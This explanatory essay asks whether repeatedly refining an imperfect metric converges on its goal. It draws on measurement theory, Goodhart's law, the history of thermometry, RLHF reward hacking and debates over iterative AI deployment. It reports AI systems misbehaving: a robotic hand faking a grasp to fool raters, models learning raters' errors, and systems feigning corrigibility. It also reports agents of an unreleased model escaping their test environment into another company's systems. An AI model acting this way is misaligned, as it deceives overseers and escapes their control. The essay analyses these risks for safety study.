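# Whether repeatedly refining an imperfect metric leads to the intended goal

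## What a metric, its errors and convergence are

People who build or run a system often cannot measure what they want from it, so they measure something close to it and try to improve that number. The engineering argument for this is that a rough measure is good enough at the start, because its faults will show up in use and people will correct them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a recent version of the argument for software agents that learn by collecting reward. A designer writes down a rough reward, and "a limited number of targeted adjustments" may then bring the agent back to near-optimal behaviour. Whether the argument works depends on what kind of error the measure contains and what counts as correcting it.

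### Target, metric and feedback

The target is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The metric, or proxy, is the measurable stand-in that people optimise instead. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples: people who care about education measure test scores, people who care about health count steps, and governments that care about welfare track gross domestic product.

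Metrics fall short of their targets in different ways. As Neth points out, a metric may leave out features that matter, as when a university department counts publications and ignores how original they are. It may include the right features but weight them wrongly. Or it may track something nobody wants for its own sake, chosen because it has tended to accompany the target. Wrong weights are probably the easiest fault to repair, since more data can improve them. To add a missing feature, someone has to think of it and then find a way to measure it.

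Metrologists, who study measurement, similarly distinguish what they want to measure from the number they obtain. Their vocabulary defines the "measurand" as the quantity intended to be measured. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* notes that analysts therefore have to think clearly about what they are going to measure, and state it, before they report a result.

Feedback means the judgements or data people use to correct the metric, such as ratings, audits, complaints or trial results. It is also a measurement of the target, so it has its own errors. Refinement is the cycle in which people optimise for a metric, find out where it misleads them, revise it and optimise again.

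### Noise and bias

Noise is error that varies at random between measurements and averages to zero. Bias is error that has the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, similarly gives formal definitions of random error as error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" over repeated measurements, and systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably.

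Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kg weighs himself many times on a bathroom scale and takes the mean. The scale reads 1 kg too high on average, so the readings cluster around 71 kg, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from their average) of 2 kg. The University of Maryland's *Random vs Systematic Error* gives the standard formula for the scatter of a mean of *n* readings, which is the scatter of one reading divided by √*n*. The 1 kg offset stays the same however many readings he averages.

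| Readings averaged | Scatter of the mean | Offset | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kg | 1 kg | 2.24 kg |
| 100 | 0.2 kg | 1 kg | 1.02 kg |
| 10,000 | 0.02 kg | 1 kg | 1.0002 kg |

(The last column is the square root of the squared scatter plus the squared offset.) The first hundred readings reduce the error a lot, but the next 9,900 barely reduce it further, and they leave the person very confident of weighing 71 kg. Because the readings agree with one another, nothing in them reveals the problem. According to the Maryland page, even experienced researchers have trouble detecting systematic errors. A 20 kg reference weight would help. If the scale shows 21 kg for it on average, the person can subtract 1 kg from every reading, a correction that JCGM allows for a systematic error of known size. The reference weight serves as an independent yardstick, meaning a measurement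 of the target that the system is not optimised for and that does not share the metric's errors.

A constant offset is harmless for some purposes. A scale that adds a kilogram to every reading still shows which of two people is heavier. Bias damages optimisation when it differs between the options. Suppose a judge gives long essays half a point more than they deserve. This doesn't affect the ranking while all the essays are the same length. Once writers start competing for the judge's marks, they can easily gain half a point by writing more, so the essays get longer.

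### A metric learned from human judgements

Much of the experimental evidence on refinement comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI models to produce what people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The reward model is the metric, and the human judgements are the feedback. Developers use a metric because, as OpenAI explains, people have to check carefully how helpful or accurate an answer is, whereas a reward model's prediction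 takes little effort to obtain. Developers can refine the metric by collecting new judgements on the newly trained model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

### Two gaps

A reward model can be wrong because it predicts the raters badly, or because it predicts them well and the raters are wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate these two mismatches, and the separation applies to any metric that people fit to feedback. Write *M* for the value the metric gives to some option, *T* for its value by the target, and *F* for the value that the feedback would give it if one could collect an unlimited amount. Then

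$$M - T = (M - F) + (F - T).$$

In the scale example, *M* is the mean so far, *F* is 71 kg and *T* is 70 kg. With more readings, *M* converges to *F*, but the distance between *F* and *T* stays the same because it doesn't depend on *M*. With a reward model, the gap between metric and feedback can come from noise, but also from a model that is too small or training data that lacks the relevant cases. More and better-chosen judgements can shrink that gap, but the gap between feedback and target closes only if the feedback changes.

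Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those evaluators' judgements perfectly would have given the hand the top score. Collecting more of the same judgements would have reinforced this error.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the same trouble into a formula. It writes the learned reward as

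$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where *q* is how acceptable an answer truly is, *s* is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share that is on target. Further comparisons from the same judges would pin this mixture down more precisely, but there is no reason to expect them to raise α. The paper also constructs a small case in which RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

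This affects how far we can trust laboratory results. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model to know the true score of every answer. Their experiment therefore has, by design, no gap between the feedback and the target, which they name as the main limitation of their work. OpenAI also grants that human preferences can fail to capture what people care about, then sets the issue aside to do the mathematics.

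### What "it converges" can mean

Convergence is the approach to a fixed end point over repeated rounds. Someone who claims that refinement converges could mean that the metric comes to match the target, so that every option gets the right score. They could also mean that the results become the best ones by the target, whatever their scores, or only that the remaining error stays acceptably small. People easily confuse these claims, but none can safely be inferred from another.

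A metric can produce the best results without matching the target. A scale that reads 1 kg high for everyone still identifies the heaviest person. More worryingly, a metric can match the target closely on average and still select the worst option. For example, if 1,000 options have true worths from 0 to 100, a metric could score 999 of them exactly right and give the remaining one, which is worthless, a score of 101. Its average error would be only about a tenth of a point, but the top-scoring option would be the worthless one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between metric and target in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximising the metric maximises the target.

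Judging whether the error is tolerable requires a standard of comparison. Neth defines two, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome and the shortfall from the situation before anyone optimised. In his toy example, true value is the sum of two goods, *x* and *y* (happiness and beauty, say), neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a metric that counts only *x* raises *x* to about 4.25 and reduces *y* to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss of about 2.4 against the best outcome and 1.75 against a starting point of (3, 3). Against a starting point of (2, 2) it is a gain of 0.25, so someone who started there could reasonably say that the metric worked.

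Convergence describes long-run behaviour, and Neth notes that speed cannot be inferred from his long-run results without further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds. The same caution applies to optimistic results.

### Goodhart's law

The usual objection to the engineering argument is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give his original version, on which a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down when people lean on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that version to Strathern, while Gao and colleagues credit Hoskin. (The popular version uses "target" for the number that people optimise,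 which is the metric, and not for what they want.)

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing the options with the highest metric also chooses those whose errors happened to be favourable. Height helps in basketball, but as MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes, a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3".
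- Extremal: extreme values of the metric occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, just when the damage is greatest.
- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship that made the metric useful. Someone who relies on a region's past wind speeds and fills the region with windmills may slow the wind enough to invalidate the figures.
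- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, work on the metric. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Each kind of error needs a different refinement. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an inexact metric always produces some regressional error, but in the simplest case, where the noise is normally distributed, the target still rises with the metric, though by less than the metric suggests. Gao and colleagues used this result to diagnose their own experiment. Their true score rose and then fell under continued optimisation, which they call overoptimisation. Noise of this kind could not fully explain the fall, so they attributed it mainly to the extremal mechanism. They give the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour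 length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any it has learned from. Fixing this requires someone to judge the new, very long answers, because averaging more of the old judgements would not help. Causal errors require a test of what happens when people intervene. Adversarial errors are harder still to fix, since whoever gamed the old metric can study the revised one.

The effect of Goodhart's law also varies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which the outcome of very strong optimisation depends on tails, meaning how often very large values occur. If very large values of the target are more common than very large errors in the metric, optimising hard stays useful. As large errors become relatively more common, the correlation between metric and target among the top-scoring options falls to zero, and if the tail of errors is heavy enough, further optimisation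 does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also states that not every proxy becomes harmful.

### Where the positions part

The engineering argument holds that refinement is enough, because the starting metric's faults are limited in number and people can find them. The opposing position is that refinement fails where it matters most. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how this can happen through a feedback loop in which the model under training exploits the reward model's blind spots and repeated rounds lead away from what people want. The paper also proposes a modified training objective to prevent the collapse, which gives some support to a third position, that refinement works under conditions that can be specified. These conditions can be demanding. Neth discusses a proof that a proxy that changes over time can reach the true optimum,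 but objects that the method requires measuring how the target responds to each feature. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He finds it more plausible to stop whenever things get worse and then build a better metric. This approach doesn't guarantee the best outcome, and it still assumes that people can tell when things are getting worse.

The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether repetition removes the error, which depends on how much of it is noise and how much is bias. The second is whether correction keeps up with optimisation, since each round of optimising moves the system into situations that the last round of feedback did not cover. The third is whether the people giving feedback can see what is wrong.

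## The case that refining a rough metric is enough

People who hold that refinement is enough rarely claim that the metric will end up matching the target. They claim that the remaining error will become small enough to live with. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains every step of this argument as it applies to AI:

1. Errors show up in use. Tests before release are essential, "but deployment reveals behaviors they miss."
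2. People can fix what shows up. By starting small, OpenAI writes, "we were able to find and address gaps before expanding access."
3. Fixes accumulate. "What we learn from deployment can then become part of stronger evaluations and safeguards."
4. The errors left over are tolerable. OpenAI's new safeguards still missed some unwanted actions, but it rates all of these as "low-severity".
5. No early error is fatal. Developers limit access at first and keep "the ability to pause or roll back when needed."

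If all five premises hold, people who keep refining a rough metric will end up close enough to what they want.

According to this argument, people can refine a metric without first defining the target, as long as they can recognise particular failures when they see them. They don't have to catch every failure at once. If each round removes half of the remaining faults and adds no new ones, ten rounds leave about one fault in a thousand. OpenAI applies the argument both to training and to its safety tests, which are also metrics.

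### The thermometer as a precedent

The best precedent is probably the development of the thermometer, which Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early makers of thermometers could not observe temperature directly, so they inferred it from something they could observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do this they needed to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but they could not test that without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this circle the "problem of nomic measurement", according to NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

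People first judged temperature by bodily sensation. Fluids seemed to expand when things felt hotter, so people built thermoscopes, which show only whether one thing is hotter than another. They soon used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that had justified building them. Isaac points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019) that caves feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

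Temperature scales required fixed points, and boiling water was an awkward one. In the 1770s even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water in an attempt to observe "true" boiling. The airless water reached 112.2°C and then boiled explosively. His attempt to purify the standard had made it worse, but the failure was obvious, and investigators eventually got a steadier reference from steam at standard pressure.

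Thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C still disagreed in between, as figures from Chang's book show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

De Luc tried to settle which thermometer liquid was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. Where he calculated 40 degrees (on a scale with boiling at 80), the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which the chemist John Dalton disputed, so the calculated temperatures were as uncertain as the thermometer readings.

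Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, reasoned that a type of thermometer cannot be accurate if thermometers of that type give different readings at the same temperature. In his results of 1847, when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass read 354°C and one of crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers with air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air for high temperatures. He still used a mercury thermometer to correct for the air in his apparatus's thin tubes, although his results had discredited that type. Because the tubes held little air, the mercury thermometer's error hardly affected the result.

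Regnault's test could rule out mercury, but it couldn't prove that air thermometers were accurate, since they might all share an error and still agree, as the bathroom scale's readings did. Instruments that worked in different ways provided more support. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all of them gave about −40°C.

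William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then looked for a definition of temperature that did not depend on any substance. He proposed one in 1848, and by 1854 he had replaced it, having accepted James Joule's claim that heat and work can turn into each other. On the new definition, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that a perfectly reversible engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other:

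$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

Nobody can build such an engine, so Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening, measured how far they departed from ideal behaviour, and calculated the resulting error in an air thermometer. Their corrections, reproduced in NYU's notes, were at most about 0.4°C between 0°C and 300°C, so Regnault had chosen well in using the air thermometer, even without any theory of heat.

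A procedure from 1887, due to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, shows how people can repeat the correction. It describes a real gas by

$$pv = (1-\varphi)RT,$$

where *p* is pressure, *v* volume, *R* a constant, *T* absolute temperature and φ the gas's small departure from ideal behaviour. The experimenter first pretends that the air thermometer already shows absolute temperature, uses its readings to estimate φ, recalibrates the thermometer with that estimate, and starts again. At the melting point of ice and standard pressure φ is only about 0.0012, so the pretence was nearly true to begin with. Even so, someone has to check for each gas that the corrections actually get smaller.

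### What Chang means by epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People build each stage of knowledge on the previous one to better serve a goal of inquiry, such as accuracy or consistency. "We start from where we stand," he says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. Some rounds enrich the old system, as when thermometers added numbers to what thermoscopes showed, and others correct it. Chang compares correction to looking through his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches on them.

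An example that he takes from Fahrenheit makes the arithmetic clear. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in changed the result. To avoid this, the vessel has to start at the temperature of the mixture, which is the unknown. Chang's suggestion is to start the vessel halfway between the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat. Suppose the fluids are at 20° and 80°, the mixture would settle at 60° on its own, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature. Then each reading is

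$$t_{n+1} = 0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times t_n.$$

Starting from 50°, the readings are 59°, 59.9° and 59.99°. But if the thermometer reads 1° too high, the same rounds lead to 61° because they don't remove the bias.

Chang says that temperature measurements improved by standards such as consistency and scope, not that they approached the true temperature. NYU's notes quote him as writing that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", because nobody could use the truth to check. The engineering argument needs more than this, because a designer has a particular goal and a consistent metric could still fail to measure it.

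Isaac is more optimistic about what measurement achieves. He accepts Chang's history but argues that methods with different assumptions would not keep producing the same number unless it reflected something real. Early in the twentieth century, for example, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a mole of substance from the jitter of suspended particles, and Robert Millikan got a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops. Isaac adds the condition that the world has to remain stable when people probe it.

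The analogy with most metrics is weakest on that condition. Mercury expands the same way whatever reading people want, but a school that gains money from its test results changes what it teaches, and an AI model trained to raise a score changes in whatever way raises it. Because no one was optimising the temperature readings, the thermometer was refined without the pressure that makes refinement difficult.

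A defender can reply that refinement still works when a system responds to the metric, as long as each revision provokes less new distortion than it removes. Fahrenheit's vessel changed the temperature he was trying to measure, but the readings still converged because each disturbance was a tenth of the one before. People can also keep some measurements out of the optimisation as an independent check. Both replies seem right to the extent that people can do these things, but thermometry provides no evidence on whether they can do them with a system under training.

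### Iterative deployment as a policy

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment, meaning that it releases AI systems in steps and learns from how people use them. *How we think about safety and alignment*, posted in or shortly before March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), is its main statement of the argument. It says that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump, and OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

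This argument depends heavily on the assumption that progress is gradual. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, and developers will have seen similar ones before. OpenAI qualifies this by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Critics attacked the premise that no early error is fatal. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and said the post tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI has since reworded its post. The version Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in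 *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* called the caution of the GPT-2 period "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The current text calls it "outsized" and says that in a discontinuous world, safety lessons come from such caution.

In July 2026 OpenAI restated the policy after a model built for very long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use that no existing test had captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that people can fix failures they have seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had already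 misbehaved. OpenAI says that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures.

The same month, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* summarises an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive called this the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. He still defends the basic argument. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times, says that on 18 November 2026 he described such incidents as lessons and said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront it with reality. But OpenAI now takes smaller steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from the same day, requires a safety review before a model moves from research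 to internal use or from internal use to public release.

The latest version of the argument, from 30 November 2026, is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. It says developers should keep building smarter AI, but wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. This changes the argument substantially, because OpenAI no longer assumes that errors will show up or that early errors will be survivable. It asks developers to demonstrate something close to both before they proceed.

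### The basin of attraction

Each fix might create new problems, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has offered a reason to expect fixes to accumulate in corrigible systems, meaning systems that accept correction and help with it. He claims that a roughly corrigible system lies in a "basin of attraction", a mathematical term for a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end point, much as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. A roughly corrigible system helps people find its faults, including the faults in its corrigibility. Each correction then produces a system that helps more with the next one, so designers would only have to make the first version roughly corrigible.

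A made-up formula shows what the claim involves. Let *d* be the system's distance from full corrigibility, and suppose that each round of correction changes it to

$$d_{n+1} = \frac{d_n^2}{0.5}.$$

A system that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01. One that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.72 and then past 1, because it is uncooperative enough to make correction counterproductive. The designers follow the same procedure in both cases, so they need to know that the basin exists and that their system started inside it.

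In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms, who has his own proposal for building corrigible AI, gives a careful and rather pessimistic defence of iterating from an imperfect start. He imagines a system of roughly human-level intelligence that runs as thousands of copies. People control the number of copies, can read the system's reasoning, and have trained it on many examples of corrigible behaviour, some of them mistaken. Harms expects such a system to work hard to find schemes and problems in its own thinking, and to report them.

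The main objection, from John Wentworth, is that training rewards behaviour that looks corrigible to people and puts no direct pressure on how the system thinks. A system could score well by pretending to search its own mind. Harms answers with the example of a student who passes algebra tests. The student might be cheating or have memorised a few tricks, but the examiner can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for essays, and each pass is further evidence that the student knows algebra. He would similarly isolate copies of the AI and try to make them believe that nobody is watching. He grants that this can't truly show what the system would do once deployed. He also points out that the system only has to behave well in conditions where people are still correcting it, and its training covered similar conditions.

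This reply partly answers the claim that observation tells us nothing, but it gives no reason to think that a trained system starts inside the basin, and Harms doesn't claim otherwise. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from sudden jumps in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. Treating these as independent, he multiplies the chances of avoiding each (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3) and gets about an 11% chance of avoiding all three. He calls building a corrigible superintelligence this way reckless and argues only that failure isn't certain.

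### Turner's argument from imperfect human values

Even successful correction will leave some error. A common worry is that strong enough optimisation will find and magnify that error until nothing of value remains. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes this in an August 2022 essay on his website, turntrout.com.

He begins with a version of the worry that he accepts. A raffle winner may choose one prize from a book worth 10 points and many widgets worth 1 point each. The winner's estimates of their value are unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1 point for the book and 4 for each widget. With 10 widgets, the most overrated one will look worth about 7 points on average, so the winner usually takes the book. With 100 widgets, that average rises to about 11, and with 1,000, to about 14. The more widgets the winner considers, the more likely he is to choose one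 instead of the book.

Turner then applies the worry to his brother, who cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. If any imperfection leads to disaster under strong optimisation, a superintelligent version of his brother with absolute power would create a future that Turner considers worthless. Turner instead thinks that future would contain a lot of value for him, though he grants that it could be bad in other ways. So either his brother's care is somehow perfect, or some imperfections don't lead to disaster.

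Most of the essay is a dialogue with an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the worry, though Turner does not claim that the real Yudkowsky would endorse these lines. The imagined Yudkowsky says that evolution built people to care about their relatives, that people don't search hard enough to trigger the worst effects, and that an AI will not think like them. Turner replies that evolution explains where the care came from, but not why it survives in a modern world so unlike the one that shaped it. He also says he would never rate a trillion plans and carry out the top one, because he knows, as a wiser version of himself would, that this procedure selects for his own mistakes.

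Turner has since added a warning that he finds the presentation "somewhat confused" and now better understands where the problems in the standard picture arise. He also concedes in a footnote that people may find it hard to become much more intelligent while keeping their values, although he thinks the main point should still hold. That point seems to count against the claim that every imperfection is fatal, but it gives only limited support for refinement, because it rests on Turner's predictions about people he knows well, none of whom has ever had that much power. The usual way of training an AI on a reward model is also closer to the raffle example than to the example of his brother, because it pushes towards whatever scores highest.

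### Which premises are empirical

Most of the engineering argument can be tested against evidence. To find out whether errors show up in use, people can plant known faults and count how many the usual feedback catches, or compare that feedback with an independent measure. They can test whether a fix works by checking whether the same failure comes back. A fix might work and still cause a new fault elsewhere, so to find out whether fixes accumulate, someone has to retest the old failures after every revision and count the new ones.

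One premise of the argument is that the leftover errors are tolerable. People can measure how large the errors are, but how much error is acceptable is a value judgement, and the people harmed by the errors may judge differently from those who designed the metric.

Whether an early error could be fatal is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it by trying many times and counting the disasters. Repetition also adds to the risk. If each round carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible error, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without one is only about 61%. To keep the total risk low, the risk per round would have to fall, and a record of safe rounds with weaker systems is poor evidence that it will.

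## The case that refinement fails where it matters most

People who hold this position usually accept that refinement works in most fields, as John Wentworth does in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Wentworth argues that if refinement can make AI safe, humanity probably survives, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where refinement fails.

This argument is about where to direct effort, and it doesn't show that refinement will break down. To show that, Wentworth needs specific ways refinement can fail. He mentions two familiar ones, a sudden jump in AI capability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive people, but he thinks other breakdowns are more robust. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have described more. Each of these claims contradicts a premise of the engineering argument, and any of them could be true even if the others are false.

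### Fixes that hide the fault

Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about errors, so he pays developers for changes that reduce the rate of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. A developer can get rid of a message by fixing the fault or, often more easily, by removing the code that reports it. Wentworth expects the developers to end up writing software that fails silently, so that the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before.

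Suppose the software starts with 1,000 faults, and in each round the developers clear half of the faults still on the dashboard. They repair four out of five of these and silence the rest.

| Rounds | Faults on the dashboard | Silenced faults | Actual faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| 3 | 125 | 175 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 201 |

The software has improved a lot, but more rounds won't improve it further, because nobody can see the 200 faults that remain. The premise that fixes accumulate is only partly true here, since some of the fixes removed the evidence of a fault without correcting it. How much this matters depends on the share of faults that developers silence (one in five is an arbitrary choice) and on how serious those faults are.

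Wentworth thinks RLHF works like the executive's scheme. Mistakes that raters notice become rarer, while those they consistently overlook survive or spread. Selection is enough to cause this, even if the AI is neither cunning nor very capable. Wentworth therefore calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. That seems too strong, because his argument applies to any organisation that trains away the problems it can see without finding their causes.

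One objection is that companies create incentives like the executive's all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that large organisations do hide problems at every level, that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, and that humanity survived because twentieth-century capabilities were not enough to easily wipe it out. This reply concedes quite a lot to the engineering argument, because it allows that hidden faults in ordinary metrics may be harmful without being fatal. The case against refinement is therefore strongest where one hidden fault could do enormous damage.

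### Not knowing what to look for

Faults can also stay hidden when nobody has an incentive to hide them. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Adding lead made engines run more smoothly, so people who judged the fuel by how engines ran saw nothing to correct. But lead also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed this. According to Wentworth, a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and general use of leaded petrol became that test.

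If other technologies are like leaded petrol, the premise that errors show up in use is false, or true only after most of the damage is done. The example is imperfect, though, because people knew lead was poisonous long before they put it in petrol, so they had some idea of what to look for. It better supports the narrower claim that slow, widespread harm can go uncorrected for a long time.

Wentworth gives an imaginary example that better isolates the problem of ignorance. In it, he asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he publishes the plans. He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing how well it generates power would not have prompted him to ask.

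Having another AI suggest the questions that people fail to ask might not help. Wentworth illustrates this with a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of manure, coal and brimstone. One adviser says that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. Experts are similarly hard to judge, since someone who knows little about software has trouble telling a good engineer from a bad one.

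Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is more optimistic about checking, because he thinks verifying a solution is much easier than generating one in almost every area of research and development. The lord could, for example, set fire to a pinch of the powder. Wentworth calls such experiments dubious, because the lord would be following a procedure he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't trust. Christiano's point seems right where a short, safe test can settle the matter. It is much less reassuring about leaded petrol, because no such test existed for the long-term harm.

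### Goals that are easy to measure

People may know that a metric is misleading them and still lose the ability to fix it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length, explains how this could happen. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not which ones help him figure out whether he *should*, because his vote doesn't show whether he reasoned well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

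Goals that are easy to measure have always had an advantage over goals that are hard to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises the argument that AI could make this worse, because the advantage is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. As AI gets more powerful, people would then pursue measurable goals long after those goals stop correlating with what they want. The critique doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that its objections are decisive.

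In Christiano's example of law enforcement, the authorities aim to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. Christiano expects patches to work for a while, as people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. For instance, they might start to survey victims anonymously so that the police can't improve their figures by discouraging complaints. Eventually, though, the authorities achieve their aims by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

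In the next stage, the whole system has become too complicated for people to work out the right patch by reasoning. They therefore choose patches by trial and error too, and judge them by something easy to measure. This second metric has the same fault as the one it is meant to correct. For example, if they choose the survey method that makes the public most confident in the police, they may choose one that misses the victims. Finally, large attempts at reform meet opposition from the many systems pursuing simple goals. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

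On this account, the premise that people can fix the flaws that show up is true at first but later becomes false. This makes the account hard to test, because we would expect a long record of successful patches early on whether or not the later stages ever come.

In the discussion below his essay, Christiano says that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also says that if developers train AI systems to bring about events that people would rate as acceptable on video, the videos will still look fine to the raters when things have gone badly wrong, because noticing the failure would require understanding facts that are too complicated for them.

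Carl Shulman, another participant in that discussion, argues that a half-controlled world like this would not last. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks. This is a good reply if people can tell which of two systems is better aligned, but in Christiano's scenario they no longer can.

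### Learning the raters' errors

Yudkowsky disputes the premise that the errors left after refinement are tolerable. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." An AI that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn these errors too, so a more capable learner matches the feedback more closely without getting closer to the intended goal.

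For example, suppose raters judge whether 1,000 answers are accurate. They check that each answer cites a source but never open the source, so they misjudge 50 of them. A reward model that predicts whether an answer is accurate will match 950 of their judgements. One that predicts whether an answer looks accurate to someone who doesn't open the source will match all 1,000, so training favours it. A less capable learner might have treated the 50 errors as noise and ended up closer to the target by accident. Christiano agrees with this part of the argument, and expects training to favour systems that predict the process that produces their scores, including its imperfections.

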